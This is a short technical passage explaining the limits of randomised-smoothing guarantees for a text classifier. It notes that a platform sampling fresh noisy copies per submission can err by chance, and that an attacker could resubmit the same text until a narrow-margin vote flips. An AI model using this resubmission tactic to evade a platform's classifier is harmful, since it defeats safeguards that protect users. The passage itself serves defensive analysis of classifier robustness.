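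The guarantee from randomised smoothing applies to the vote over all possible copies, so a platform that draws a new sample for each submission can still make a mistake by chance. If the correct class has a true share of 51%, it will get less than half the vote in a sample of 1,000 copies about a quarter of the time, and an attacker could resubmit the same text until that happened. A larger margin largely removes the problem. In the 700-word example, changing two words leaves the correct class with at least 56% of the vote, and a platform sampling 1,000 copies would misclassify the text less than once in 10,000 submissions.
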